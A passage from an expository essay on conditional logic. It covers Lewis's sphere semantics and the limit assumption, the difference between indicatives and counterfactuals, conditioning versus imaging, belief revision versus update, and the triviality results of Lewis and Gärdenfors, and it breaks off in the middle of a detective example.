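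There are no closest antecedent worlds here, so a theory that requires the consequent to hold only at those worlds would make every conditional with this antecedent true. Lewis mocked this result with a similar example, that if he were more than seven feet tall, he would bump his head on the sky.

With spheres, we don't need a closest world. For every length above one inch, let there be a sphere of worlds where the line is at least an inch long and no longer than that length. The sphere for one and a half inches contains worlds where the line is longer than an inch, and the line is shorter than two inches in every world in that sphere. So it is true that if the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been shorter than two.

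By the same reasoning, if the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been shorter than 1.1 inches, shorter than 1.01 inches, and so on. These counterfactuals are all true, but no line longer than an inch satisfies all their consequents. John Pollock and Hans Herzberger considered such results decisive support for the limit assumption. Lewis suggested that anyone who wants a limit could add an impossible world, understood as a set of sentences, to serve as one. No proof could derive a contradiction from these sentences, because a proof uses only finitely many premises and any finite number of the sentences are true together in some possible world.

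Stalnaker defended the limit assumption by appealing to context. In most conversations, tiny differences, such as those under a millimetre, don't matter, so the worlds do not get closer without end. This leaves many lengths tied, and vagueness can again allow several selection functions that break the ties differently. If every difference matters, he argued, it is inappropriate to use the antecedent, just as it would be to speak of "the shortest line longer than one inch". Kocurek gives a good reason to doubt this. Even when every difference matters, we can sensibly say that if the line were more than an inch long, it would be too long for our purposes.

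Ignoring tiny differences in length would not be enough to guarantee a closest world. Lewis's 1981 paper gives an example that involves no measurement. Suppose that infinitely many independent facts hold in the actual world, and that one world is closer than another if it keeps all the facts that the other keeps and at least one more. Let the antecedent be that infinitely many of these facts fail. In any world where the antecedent is true, we can restore one fact and still have infinitely many failures, so there is always a closer world where it is true. To guarantee a closest one, we would have to ignore most of the ways worlds can differ, and Lewis thought it an open question whether a plausible theory could do so.

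### What the limit assumption does to completeness

Lewis concluded that the limit assumption makes no difference to the logic of counterfactuals. Kocurek agrees, but only for the assumption as Lewis stated it, which is restricted to propositions that some sentence expresses. If the assumption covers every set of worlds, strong completeness fails. The earlier premises about p1, p2, p3 and so on, which describe closer and closer worlds without end, are an example of this failure.

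Kocurek's argument does not depend on uniqueness or centring, so allowing ties, as Lewis does, does not avoid it. But if we give up the limit assumption, all the premises in this example can be true together. We can let each pn be true in one world only, with the world for pn+1 always closer than the world for pn, and draw a sphere between each neighbouring pair.

Dorr and Mandelkern (2024), in *Sequence and Consequence*, prove that C2 fails to be strongly complete in the same way. They also show that C2 is decidable, meaning a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. Kocurek and colleagues trace the discovery that strong completeness fails to van Fraassen in 1974, and list several logicians who later found it independently.

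Dorr and Mandelkern describe how to restore strong completeness by specifying which sets of worlds count as propositions and requiring only those sets to have a closest member. In their example, the worlds are the numbers from zero upwards, zero is the actual world, and smaller numbers are closer. The sentence p1 is true from 1/2 upwards, p2 from 1/3 upwards, and so on. Each sentence has a closest world where it is true. But the set of worlds where at least one of them is true contains every number above zero, so it has no closest member, just as there is no shortest line longer than an inch. The model is acceptable because this set does not count as a proposition.

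Kocurek and colleagues show that once the quantifiers "all" and "some" are added, no axiom system captures Stalnaker's logic, even if the full limit assumption is dropped, because his other conditions already produce a version of it. Their proof relies on uniqueness and on Stalnaker's fourth condition. They leave open whether some weaker quantified logics without these conditions are both attractive and possible to axiomatise.

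### The basic logic V

Lewis's weakest system, V, describes what holds for nested spheres with no further conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis's Conditional Logic* gives Donald Nute's axioms for Lewis's preferred logic, VC. If we leave out the two that depend on centring, we have V. In addition to the truths of propositional logic, its axioms are:

| Name | Axiom | In words |
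|---|---|---|
| ID | A □→ A | If A had been so, A would have been so. |
| MOD | (¬A □→ A) ⊃ (B □→ A) | What is necessary would have been so under any supposition. |
| CSO | ((A □→ B) ∧ (B □→ A)) ⊃ ((A □→ C) ≡ (B □→ C)) | Antecedents that would each bring about the other's truth have the same consequences. |
| CV | (A □→ B) ⊃ (((A ∧ C) □→ B) ∨ (A □→ ¬C)) | We may add C to the antecedent unless C would have been false. |

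The rules are modus ponens, replacement of logically equivalent formulas, and a rule for reasoning within the consequent. By the last rule, if some consequents together entail D, then counterfactuals with those consequents and the same antecedent entail the counterfactual with that antecedent and consequent D. CSO corresponds to axiom a7 of C2.

CV restores part of what we lost by rejecting strengthening the antecedent. Suppose that A is possible, A □→ B is true, and A □→ ¬C is false. Then some sphere S contains an A-world, and A ⊃ B holds throughout S. S must also contain a world where A ∧ C is true, since otherwise A ⊃ ¬C would hold throughout S and A □→ ¬C would be true. B is true in every such world in S, so (A ∧ C) □→ B is true.

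In the coffee example, CV lets us add "with a clean spoon" to the antecedent "if the coffee had contained sugar", provided that the spoon might have been clean. It does not let us add diesel oil, because if the coffee had contained sugar, it would not have contained diesel oil.

### Conditions on the spheres

Lewis obtained the rest of his logics by adding conditions to V. The table follows *PUC-Logic* (2014) for the limit assumption and Stalnaker's condition, and *A significance-based account of ceteris paribus counterfactuals* (2023) for the two kinds of centring. □A means that A is true in every accessible world, and ◇A means that A is true in at least one.

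| Condition | Requirement for each world w | Axiom to add |
|---|---|---|
| Total reflexivity (T) | w lies in at least one of its own spheres. | □A ⊃ A |
| Weak centring (W) | w has at least one sphere and lies in all of them. | (A □→ B) ⊃ (A ⊃ B) |
| Centring (C) | The set {w} is a sphere around w. | The axiom for W, and (A ∧ B) ⊃ (A □→ B) |
| Limit assumption (L) | If an A-world is within reach, some smallest sphere contains one. | None |
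| Stalnaker's condition (S) | If an A-world is within reach, some sphere contains exactly one. | (A □→ B) ∨ (A □→ ¬B) |
| Uniformity (U) | Every world within reach of w has the same worlds within reach as w. | □A ⊃ □□A and ◇A ⊃ □◇A |
| Absoluteness (A) | Every world within reach of w has the same spheres as w. | (A ≺ B) ⊃ □(A ≺ B) and ¬(A ≺ B) ⊃ □¬(A ≺ B) |

The letters give the systems their names. VC, which is V with centring, is Lewis's logic of counterfactuals. Adding Stalnaker's condition gives VCS, which is equivalent to C2. Stalnaker's logic is therefore the special case of Lewis's in which no two worlds tie for closest. If every world is within reach of every other, the logic of counterfactuals is VCU. Lewis proved that all these systems are decidable. If a formula with n subformulas is not a theorem, it is false in some model with at most 2ⁿ worlds, so we can check whether it is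 a theorem by searching through those models.

VC includes full centring, which is controversial. Suppose someone asserts a counterfactual with antecedent A and consequent C, and you know that A is true. If C is false, the reply "Wrong, since in fact A and yet not C" requires only weak centring. Replying "Right, since in fact A and indeed C" when C is true requires full centring. Lewis admitted that he found the case for the first reply more compelling. Anyone who accepts only that reply can use VW, in which another world may be as close to the actual world as the actual world is to itself.

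G. Lee Bowie argued that Lewis's account of similarity conflicts with centring. If some respects of comparison have no weight, worlds that differ from ours only in those respects should be as similar to our world as it is to itself. Lewis replied that there may be no such worlds. For example, the ratio of vowels to consonants doesn't matter when we compare two philosophers' writings, but writings that matched in every respect that does matter would match word for word, and so would have the same ratio. This shows that centring can hold even if some respects have no weight, but not that it must.

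Absoluteness cannot usefully be combined with centring. Suppose both hold, and let v be any world within reach of w. By centring, {w} is a sphere around w and {v} is a sphere around v. By absoluteness, {v} is also a sphere around w. Since spheres are nested, one of these sets must contain the other, so v and w are the same world. Only w is then within reach of w, and A □→ B is true exactly when A ⊃ B is. With weak centring, similar reasoning leaves only one non-empty sphere, and the counterfactual becomes a strict conditional. The logic of conditional belief corresponds to VTA, which includes absoluteness and so must omit both kinds of centring.

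### Worlds that we cannot compare

Spheres allow two worlds to tie but not to be incomparable. If u and v tie, and v is closer than x, then u must also be closer than x. Pollock challenged this with an electrical circuit, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that has three switches and two lights. Every switch is currently down and both lights are off. Light 1 comes on if switch 1 is up, or if switches 2 and 3 are both up. Light 2 comes on if switch 1 or switch 2 is up.

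Only switch 1 is up in world u, only switch 2 is up in world v, and switches 2 and 3 are both up in world x. Since x includes the change made in v and adds another, v is closer than x. But a different switch is changed in u, so we might decline to compare u with v or x.

If light 2 had been on, switch 3 would still have been down, because it is down in u and v, the closest worlds where light 2 is on. Light 1 might also have been on, as it is in u. By CV, if both lights had been on, switch 3 would have been down. Lewis's spheres give this result because they place u closer than x. But if u and x are incomparable, both are among the closest worlds where the two lights are on. Switch 3 is up in x, so CV fails.

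John Burgess generalised the completeness proofs to such orders in *Quick completeness proofs for some logics of conditionals* (1981). As *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) presents his result, one axiom system is sound and complete for the general class of orders, and adding a5, the axiom that distributes a conditional over "or", gives a system that is sound and complete for orders without ties or incomparable worlds. The general logic lacks CV but keeps the weaker principle that if C would have been true given A, and also given B, then it would have been true given "A or B".

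Lewis found one argument for incomparable worlds persuasive. Ordinary counterfactuals require us to compare only a few kinds of world, so it is hard to believe that our linguistic practice settles every other comparison. But he thought this counted only against a complete order that is also fully determinate. We can suppose, as Stalnaker does for ties, that practice does not decide among several complete orders. In the finite case, this makes the same simple counterfactuals true as allowing incomparable worlds does. Lewis also showed that this equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many worlds and the limit assumption fails.

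It can be hard to tell a tie from an incomparability. In Angelika Kratzer's theory, a set of facts determines the order, and one world is closer than another if every fact that holds in the second also holds in the first, along with at least one more. Suppose the facts are that Jones is a coward and that the army did not send him. One of them holds in w3 and the other in w4, while neither holds in w2. This gives the same three levels as the spheres around w1. We could call w3 and w4 tied because one fact holds in each, or incomparable because the facts are different. Every counterfactual in this model has the same truth value either way.

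### Obligation, time and belief

The mathematics does not require the order to represent similarity. Dorr and Mandelkern, who accept C2 but reject similarity as an account of conditionals, make this point about ordered models in general. Lewis knew this too, and applied his theory to other subjects. Wiley-VCH's page for his 1973 book, *Counterfactuals*, lists sections on conditional obligation, on "when next" and "when last", and on definite descriptions whose reference depends on context. None of these headings is about belief. Lewis may have mentioned belief in passing, but the headings suggest that he did not treat it as one of the main uses of spheres.

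He did come very close to it. For obligation, he ordered worlds by how good they are and dropped centring, since the actual world need not be the best. He also defined an operator that is true of A when some A-world comes before every world where A is false. For counterfactuals, this operator is useless because centring makes it equivalent to A. For obligation, it roughly means that A ought to be so. If we order worlds by plausibility instead, it means that the agent believes A.

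Lewis recommended the relevant logics for another purpose, reasoning about obligation. He wrote that systems formed from T, U, A and a condition that some world is within reach apply to it under various assumptions, and VTA is one of these systems. Later logicians have described his models in terms of plausibility. Lyon, Ciabattoni and colleagues (2023), in *Internal and External Calculi*, call Lewis's comparison of propositions "comparative plausibility" and describe the worlds in smaller spheres as more plausible, even when they present V as the basic logic of counterfactuals.

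## Two readings of "if" in the case of a soldier

Lewis's spheres can represent closeness or plausibility, and the two readings give different answers in the story of Private Jones. In the actual world, w1, Jones is a coward who stays at home. The army sends him into battle in only two of the four worlds: w2, where he is brave and stands firm, and w3, where he is a coward and runs away.

### The same worlds in two orders

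Suppose a reliable source tells the observer that the army did send Jones. She must have been wrong either about Jones, as in w2, or about the army's rule of sending only brave men, as in w3. If she trusts the rule more than her opinion of Jones, she finds w2 more plausible. Given that the army sent him, she therefore believes he is brave and stood firm. Girlando and colleagues draw only the weaker conclusion that she would stop believing he is a coward. We could conclude no more than that if she found w2 and w3 equally plausible.

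Now suppose that there is no news, and the observer wonders what would have happened if the army had sent Jones. Jones was already a coward when the army chose, and a different choice would not have made him braver. This is a reason to treat w3 as closer than w2 to w1, and so to say that he would have run away.

Both answers use the same four worlds. The observer's plausibility order might be w1, w2, w4, w3, while the order of closeness to w1 is w1, w4, w3, w2. With these orders, she can consistently accept both "if the army sent Jones, he stood firm" and "if the army had sent Jones, he would have run away".

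Context can change the second answer. Someone might say, "If the army had sent Jones, he would have been a brave man, because it sends only brave men." This speaker keeps the rule and changes Jones's character, which makes w2 the closest world. Lewis later called such reasoning backtracking, because it goes from a supposed event back to different causes. He thought we usually interpret counterfactuals in a way that excludes it.

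### Oswald and Kennedy

The best-known example of the contrast is a pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy, which Lewis used in *Counterfactuals*:

- If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Almost everyone accepts the first sentence, because we are certain that somebody killed Kennedy. To accept the second, we would also have to believe, for example, that another gunman was waiting in case Oswald failed. Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, credits Ernest Adams with first pointing out this kind of contrast, in 1970.

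The two sentences differ in what we hold fixed. When we evaluate the indicative, we hold fixed that somebody killed Kennedy, since our evidence for this is much better than our evidence about who did it. For the counterfactual, we hold fixed the circumstances before the shooting. If Oswald acted alone, nobody else was about to shoot Kennedy, so in the closest worlds where Oswald doesn't kill him, nobody else does.

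Conditional belief matches the indicative. Given that Oswald did not kill Kennedy, we believe that someone else did. This is easy to miss because logicians often explain conditional belief with a "would". Girlando and colleagues, for example, read their operator as what an agent would believe if she learned something. But that counterfactual is about the agent's beliefs. If the observer learned that the army had sent Jones, she would believe that he stood firm, even though he would have run away if the army had sent him.

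### One meaning for "if", or two?

In 1975 Stalnaker argued that indicatives and counterfactuals share the semantics he had proposed in 1968. They differ, he thought, in how the conversation restricts the selection function. People in a conversation take some things for granted, and he called the worlds where all of these things are true the context set. When we evaluate an indicative at a world in the context set, the function must select a world in the set if the antecedent is true in at least one of the set's worlds. A speaker who uses "had" and "would" signals that this restriction may not apply.

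Suppose the observer and a friend take the army's rule for granted but leave open whether Jones is brave and whether the army sent him. Their context set is {w1, w2, w4}. Among these worlds, the army sent Jones only in w2, where he stood firm, so "if the army sent Jones, he stood firm" is true. For the counterfactual, the selection function can select w3, which is outside the context set and where Jones ran away. In that case, "if the army had sent Jones, he would have run away" is true.

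Stalnaker's restriction also explains why the material conditional seems attractive for indicatives. Most people would infer "if the army sent Jones, he stood firm" from "either the army did not send him or he stood firm". This inference is invalid in C2, because if the function selects w3, the premise is true at w1 and the conclusion false. But once the speakers accept the premise, w3 is no longer in their context set. As long as they leave open that the army sent him, the indicative must be true at every world in the set. Stalnaker called such inferences reasonable, though not valid.

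Lewis thought the two kinds of conditional have different truth conditions. He held that an indicative is true exactly when the material conditional A ⊃ C is true, but that a speaker's right to assert it depends on the conditional probability of C given A. This is the probability of "A and C" divided by the probability of A. Lewis had proved that, except in trivial cases, no proposition's probability always equals this conditional probability, so he used conditional probability to explain when a speaker may assert an indicative instead of when the indicative is true.

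To see how the two can differ, suppose that the observer is no longer certain about Jones, and that her probabilities for w1, w2, w3 and w4 are 0.90, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.03. The material conditional "the army sent Jones ⊃ he ran away" is false only in w2, so its probability is 0.94. But the probability that the army sent him is 0.07, and the probability that it sent him and he ran away is 0.01, so the conditional probability is 0.01/0.07, or about 0.14. On Lewis's view, the observer should be confident that "if the army sent Jones, he ran away" is true, but she should not say it.

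The difference between the two numbers is P(¬A) × P(¬C given A). It is large when A is probably false and C is unlikely given A. Lewis used the purposes of conversation to explain why people do not assert conditionals in such cases. If the observer believes the conditional mainly because she thinks the army did not send Jones, she should say that it did not. Asserting the conditional would mislead anyone who later found out that the army had sent him. Lewis afterwards adopted Frank Jackson's view that "if" conventionally signals that the speaker would still accept A ⊃ C after learning A.

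This explains what people say better than what they think. The observer thinks "if the army sent Jones, he ran away" is probably wrong, rather than merely declining to say it. Stalnaker's account handles this better, because in the right context the indicative selects w2 and is false.

### Conditioning and imaging

The observer's probabilities can change in two ways on the supposition that the army sent Jones. The usual way is conditioning, which removes the worlds where the army did not send him and increases the other probabilities in proportion until they add up to 1. Lewis introduced a second way, imaging, which moves the probability of each world where the army did not send him to the closest world where it did. Worlds where the army sent him keep their own probability. If Jones's character stays the same, the probability of w1 moves to w3, and that of w4 moves to w2.

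| World | Jones | Before | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | coward, not sent | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| w2 | brave, sent, stands firm | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| w3 | coward, sent, runs away | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| w4 | brave, not sent | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

After conditioning, the observer thinks that Jones probably stood firm. After imaging, she thinks he probably ran away, because imaging moves w1's probability of 0.90 to w3.

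The 0.91 is also the probability that Stalnaker's theory gives to the counterfactual "if the army had sent Jones, he would have run away". The counterfactual is true at w1 and w3, because the closest world to each where the army sent him is w3, and false at w2 and w4, so its probability is 0.90 + 0.01. The same reasoning works for any antecedent A that is true in some accessible world, because imaging on A moves a world's probability to a world where C is true exactly when "if A had been so, C would have been so" is true at the original world. Lewis's definition assumes that there is always a single closest world. Peter Gärdenfors later proposed dividing the probability among the closest worlds when several tie.

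When the observer is certain that the army did not send Jones, conditioning on the army having sent him fails because it would require dividing by zero. Imaging still works, because it needs only an ordering of possible worlds by closeness.

The right number depends on what someone wants to know. A clerk who sees Jones's name on a list of soldiers at the front should use 0.14, because the listing is evidence that Jones is brave. A general who is thinking of ignoring the rule and sending Jones should use 0.91, because sending him would not make him brave. Causal decision theory, which evaluates choices by their effects instead of by what they are evidence for, developed out of this difference.

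Stalnaker's 1996 paper gives a related warning about games. When players choose separately, one player's choice cannot influence another's, but a third player may treat one choice as evidence about the other. Suppose Ann and Bob learned a game from the same teacher, and Carol does not know which opening the teacher recommended. If Carol finds out that Ann chose a certain opening, she has reason to think Bob chose it too, although Bob would have made the same choice whatever Ann did.

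Some game theorists nevertheless require that no player treat information about one opponent's choice as evidence about another's. Stalnaker thought that, in general, only a confusion of causal with evidential reasoning could motivate this requirement, a point he credits to Brian Skyrms. The causal question is what would have happened if Ann had chosen differently, and the evidential question is how Carol should revise her beliefs after learning Ann's choice.

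### Revising and updating

In 1991 the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon drew a similar distinction for beliefs without probabilities. An agent revises her beliefs when she learns that her description of an unchanged world was mistaken or incomplete, and updates them when she learns that the world has changed. Researchers still draw the distinction this way, as in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026).

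*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) illustrates it with two rooms, left and right. Each has a light that comes on when something moves in the room and stays on until somebody switches it off by hand. An agent outside believes that either both lights are on or both are off.

First, suppose she is certain nobody has entered either room, and a camera shows her that the right light is on. Since nothing has changed, both lights must have been on all along. She revises her beliefs and concludes that the left light is on too.

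Now suppose she instead sees a robot enter the right room. The right light is now on, whatever its state was before, but the robot has not affected the left room. If both lights were on, they still are, and if both were off, only the right one is on now. She therefore has no opinion about the left light after updating.

To update, we take each of the agent's live worlds separately, find the closest worlds to it where the new information is true, and combine all the worlds we find. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that their rules for update correspond to giving each world its own order of closeness. *The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models* (2013) describes the most influential example, the Possible Models Approach, which changes the truth values of as few basic sentences as possible. Starting from the world where both lights are off, we can turn the right light on by changing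 one truth value. Turning both lights on would change a second one unnecessarily.

The agent believes C after updating on A if C is true in all the closest A-worlds to each of her live worlds. Provided that closest worlds exist, this is also the condition for A □→ C to be true in all her live worlds before the update, so she believes C after the update exactly when she believed A □→ C before it. Gösta Grahne built a logic on this principle that combines update with conditionals. Bonanno notes that it is otherwise the same as Lewis's VCU.

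Imaging does the same thing with probabilities. The worlds with nonzero probability after imaging are the antecedent worlds closest to those that had nonzero probability before. Conditioning corresponds to revision when the new information is compatible with what the agent believes, because both remove the live worlds where the information is false.

In an update, every live world contributes at least one world to the result, so the agent can never rule out any of the possibilities she started with. Suppose she knows that the robot only enters a room if the other room is lit. If she sees it enter the right room, she should conclude that the left light was already on. But if she only updates on "the right light is on", she must still allow that both lights may have been off. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, likewise argue that Katsuno and Mendelzon's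 update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use.

An update also cannot repair contradictory beliefs. An agent with contradictory beliefs has no live worlds, so there is nothing to update. By contrast, revising contradictory beliefs with consistent information produces consistent beliefs.

### Bonanno's frames

Bonanno models both revision and update with what he calls a Kripke–Lewis frame. The frame has a set of worlds, a belief relation and a selection function f. The belief relation links each world to at least one world the agent considers possible there. Given a world w and a proposition A that is true in at least one world, f returns the set of worlds closest to w among those where A is true. This set must contain at least one world, and it can contain several if they tie. If A is true at w, the set must include w, a condition called weak centring.

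To find out whether the agent believes C after changing her beliefs in response to A, we apply f to each world she considers possible. She then believes C if it is true in every world f returns. Bonanno reads this as a belief in the conditional "if A is (or were) so, then C is (or would be) so".

Revision and update differ in two conditions on f. The first concerns information that is compatible with the agent's beliefs:

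- **Update:** if A is true in all the live worlds, then f must return only live worlds when we apply it to A and a live world.
- **Revision:** if A is true in at least one live world, then f must return only live worlds where A is true when we apply it to A and a live world.

The condition for revision implies the condition for update. In the example of the rooms, the only live world where the right light is on is the one where both lights are on. Revision therefore requires f to return that world even when we apply it to the world where both lights are off, whereas update allows f to return the world where only the right light is on.

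The second condition is about adding D to A. In Katsuno and Mendelzon's stronger version of update, which allows ties but no incomparable worlds, it applies only when the agent has a single live world. If D is true in some of the A-worlds closest to that world, then the closest worlds where both A and D are true must be among those closest A-worlds. For revision, Bonanno extends the condition to any number of live worlds by considering all their closest A-worlds together.

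Strengthening both conditions in this way turns the frames for the stronger update into the frames for revision. Bonanno proves that these frames capture exactly the AGM postulates, the standard rules for revision, with similar results for both versions of update. Any frame that meets the right conditions gives a way of changing beliefs that we can extend to satisfy all the corresponding rules. Conversely, given an agent's initial beliefs and any way of changing them that follows the rules, some frame produces the same result for every consistent piece of information. Pavlos Peppas and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 1996 using a different approach, describing revision as a special kind of update.

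Bonanno's conditions do not settle the original question about Jones. The observer's only live world is w1, and with a single live world the conditions for revision are the same as those for the stronger update. They allow f to return either w2 or w3 for "the army sent Jones". Which one it returns depends only on whether we use f to represent plausibility or closeness.

The conditions matter once she leaves open more than one world. Suppose she leaves open both w1 and w2. If she revises her beliefs on "the army sent Jones", f must return w2 for both worlds, so she believes that he stood firm. If she updates instead, f can return w3 for w1 and w2 for w2, which leaves her with no opinion about whether he ran away.

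Bonanno compares the first condition for revision to Stalnaker's rule for indicatives, with the live worlds serving as the context set. The comparison suggests that revision corresponds to indicatives and update to counterfactuals. But it also shows that f does not represent similarity between worlds in revision. A world where both lights are off is no more similar to a world where both are on than to one where only the right light is on. f returns the world where both are on because of what the agent believes.

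For the same reason, f cannot always stay the same when the agent's beliefs change. Consider a second agent who knows that the left light is off but has no opinion about the right one. If she learns that the right light is on, she should conclude that only the right light is on. For her revision, f applied to the world where both lights are off must therefore return the world where only the right one is on, but for the first agent it had to return the world where both are on. We need either two selection functions or two copies of the world where both lights are off, which is why Peppas and colleagues limited their claim to a fixed set of initial beliefs. For update, a single function works for both agents.

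### Supposing and learning

Bonanno also questions whether either theory describes how people respond to new information. He gives the example of Louis, a colleague who he believes is extremely uncomfortable in company and did not go to yesterday's party. If Bonanno supposes that Louis did go, he believes that Louis would have been anxious and left early. But if he learned that Louis had gone, he would need an explanation, and might decide that he had been wrong about Louis's character.

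Bonanno concludes that we can understand both revision and update as theories of supposition. The philosopher Isaac Levi had already argued this about the AGM theory. On this view, the claim that the agent believes A after revising by A is trivial, because it means only that she accepts "if A, then A". She does not have to trust every report she receives.

The example of Louis is less clear than it seems, because the supposition says what he "would have" done. The difference could be between a counterfactual, for which we keep his character fixed, and an indicative, for which we look for the most plausible explanation of his attendance. An experiment Bonanno cites supports him better. In it, supposing something affected the probabilities people assigned less than learning it did. He notes that this difference appears even when the new proposition is compatible with what people already believe.

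Stalnaker pointed out a smaller difference between learning A and supposing it. An agent who learned A would afterwards believe that she believed A, which she need not do when she merely supposes it. His models do not represent agents' later beliefs, so they treat the two cases alike.

Bonanno's results cover only beliefs about propositions that contain no conditionals. He can describe an agent as believing "if A, then C", but this sentence is not itself among the beliefs that she revises or updates. This restriction avoids the conflict that Gärdenfors proved between the AGM postulates and the Ramsey test when conditionals count as beliefs.

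## The Ramsey test and two impossibility theorems

Two theorems count against the idea that believing C given A is simply believing the proposition expressed by the indicative conditional "if A, then C". Lewis proved one for degrees of belief in 1976, and Peter Gärdenfors proved the other for plain belief in 1986. The idea is natural because an agent who believes C given A would naturally say "if A, then C". If it were right, conditional belief would need no logic of its own, because we could combine a logic of conditionals with a logic of ordinary belief. The idea looks much more promising for indicatives than for counterfactuals, where the story of Private Jones shows that it fails.

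### Stalnaker's thesis

Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, proposed that the probability of a conditional equals the conditional probability of its consequent given its antecedent:

P(A > C) = P(C | A)

For example, the probability of "if Nixon is nominated, Johnson will win" should be the probability that Johnson will win given that Nixon is nominated. Philosophers agreed on little about the logic of conditionals, but the mathematics of probability was well established, so Stalnaker hoped to use probability to learn about the logic of conditionals.

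He measured degrees of belief by the odds at which a person should be willing to bet. A conditional bet on C given A wins if A and C are both true, loses if A is true and C is false, and is off if A is false. P(C | A) determines the fair odds for this bet. An ordinary bet on the proposition A > C, however, must win or lose even when A is false. In C2, a conditional with a true antecedent is true exactly when its consequent is. The thesis therefore holds only if A > C is as probable given not-A as C is given A. If C has a probability of 2/3 given A, for example, then A > C must also have a probability of 2/3 given not-A.

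Stalnaker also wanted to cover antecedents with a probability of zero. I may be certain that someone assassinated Kennedy and still think that he would probably have won the 1964 election if no one had. The usual definition of P(C | A) doesn't apply when P(A) is zero, so Stalnaker took conditional probabilities as basic. Each condition determines the hypothetical state of knowledge that a person would be in if she knew that the condition was true.

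He then had to decide how probable a conditional should be on some further condition D. He rejected the obvious rule, P(A > C | D) = P(C | A and D), because it would make people certain of every conditional whose antecedent they reject. Suppose someone is certain that A is false, and let D be "A is false". Since she is already certain of D, P(A > C) equals P(A > C | D). By the rule, this equals P(C | A and not-A), which is 1 because Stalnaker gave everything a probability of 1 on an impossible condition. He therefore required only that the original thesis hold again within each hypothetical state of knowledge.

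With this requirement, he proved that the logic of conditionals is C2, the system he and Thomason had obtained from selection functions. The agreement between these two quite different approaches seemed to be strong evidence for the thesis.

### Lewis's proof

Lewis assumed that the thesis holds for a rational person both before and after she learns something, and that she learns by conditioning. Suppose she gives nonzero probability to both "A and C" and "A and not C".

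1. If she learned C, she would be certain of C, and so also certain of C given A. By the thesis, she would then be certain of A > C. So P(A > C | C) = 1.
2. If she learned not-C, her probability for C given A would be 0. By the thesis, so would her probability for A > C. So P(A > C | not-C) = 0.
3. Her present probability for A > C is an average of these two values, weighted by the probabilities of C and not-C. So P(A > C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C).
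4. By the thesis, P(A > C) is also equal to P(C | A). So P(C | A) = P(C).

The last equation means that A is irrelevant to C. Since the proof works for almost any A and C, hardly anything could be evidence for anything else.

For example, suppose we roll a fair die. Let A be "the number is at least 4" and C be "the number is even". Two of the three numbers from 4 to 6 are even, so P(C | A) is 2/3, but P(C) is 1/2. The thesis requires "if the number is at least 4, it is even" to have probability 2/3 and also probability 1/2, which is absurd.

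To see the source of the conflict, we can treat the six results as six worlds. Learning that the number is even must make the conditional certain, so the conditional must be true in every even world, including the one where the die shows 2 and the antecedent is false. Learning that the number is odd must reduce the conditional's probability to zero, so it must be false in every odd world. The conditional is therefore true in exactly the worlds where the number is even, so its probability is 1/2.

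We could raise the conditional's probability to 2/3 by making it true at 1, 2, 4 and 6. The thesis would then hold for someone who knows only that the die is fair. But if she then learned that the number was odd, she would give the conditional a probability of 1/3, although she would know that the number was not even.

Six worlds are too few even before anyone learns anything. The probability that the die shows 1, given that it does not show 6, is 1/5. Every set of the six worlds has a probability that is a multiple of 1/6, so none of them can be the proposition "if it does not show 6, it shows 1". Alan Hájek proved in 1989 that this problem arises whenever the number of worlds is finite, apart from trivial cases. Dividing each result into infinitely many worlds avoids the problem, but Lewis's proof applies however many worlds there are.

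Lewis considered the objection that some probability functions don't describe beliefs anybody could have. He replied that his argument requires only that if a person's probabilities are reasonable, the probabilities she would have after conditioning on what she learns are reasonable too. In 1986 he extended the argument to people who become more confident of something without becoming certain of it.

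The proof also covers Stalnaker's requirement, because the requirement applies the thesis to someone who has learned C and to someone who has learned not-C, which is all that steps 1 and 2 need. His result about C2 is still correct, because the probability functions in the hard half of his proof have only the values 0 and 1. They represent people with no uncertainty, for whom "A and C" and "A and not C" cannot both have a positive probability. His derivation of C2 therefore tells us little about people who are unsure. Lewis noted that logicians already knew of very different interpretations that make the same sentences valid.

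Stalnaker soon gave up the thesis. The probability of his conditional is instead the probability of the consequent after imaging on the antecedent, which moves the probability of each world to the closest world where the antecedent is true.

### Gärdenfors's theorem

Plain belief comes without degrees, so there are no averages to take, but a similar conflict arises. Let K be an agent's belief set, which contains everything she believes, and let K\*A be her belief set after the smallest change needed to accept A. Gärdenfors's theorem, from *Belief revisions and the Ramsey test for conditionals* (1986), concerns four conditions:

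- **Ramsey test:** "if A, then C" is in K exactly when C is in K\*A.
- **Success:** A is in K\*A.
- **Consistency:** if A is consistent, then so is K\*A.
- **Preservation:** if A is compatible with K, then everything in K is also in K\*A.

The last three conditions belong to the AGM theory of belief revision or follow from it. When belief sets contain conditionals, the Ramsey test has the surprising consequence that revision is monotone. This means that if K lies inside a larger belief set L, then L\*A contains everything in K\*A. If one agent believes everything that another does and more, she must still do so after both revise by A. To prove this, suppose that C is in K\*A. By the Ramsey test, "if A, then C" is in K. It is therefore also in L, and by the Ramsey test again, C is in L\*A.

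This should make us suspicious, because an agent with more beliefs may also have more to give up. To derive a contradiction, consider three detectives, Marsh, Nolan and Olsen, who are investigating a theft. They start with the same beliefs. They know that exactly one of the gardener, the cook and the driver is guilty, but have no opinion about which. Each detective then receives a different piece of news and adds it and its logical consequences to their beliefs, without giving up any of the old ones.

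| Detective | News | Suspects still possible | Belief on accepting that the gardener is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | The driver is innocent. | gardener, cook | The cook is guilty. |
| Nolan | The cook is innocent. | gardener, driver | The driver is guilty. |
| Olsen | The gardener is guilty. | gardener | Both of the above, if revision is monotone. |

Marsh thinks that the gardener may be innocent, so news that he is would be compatible with everything Marsh believes. By success, Marsh would accept the news. By preservation, Marsh would still believe that the driver is innocent and that exactly one suspect is guilty, so he would conclude that the cook is guilty. By the same reasoning, Nolan would conclude that the driver is guilty.

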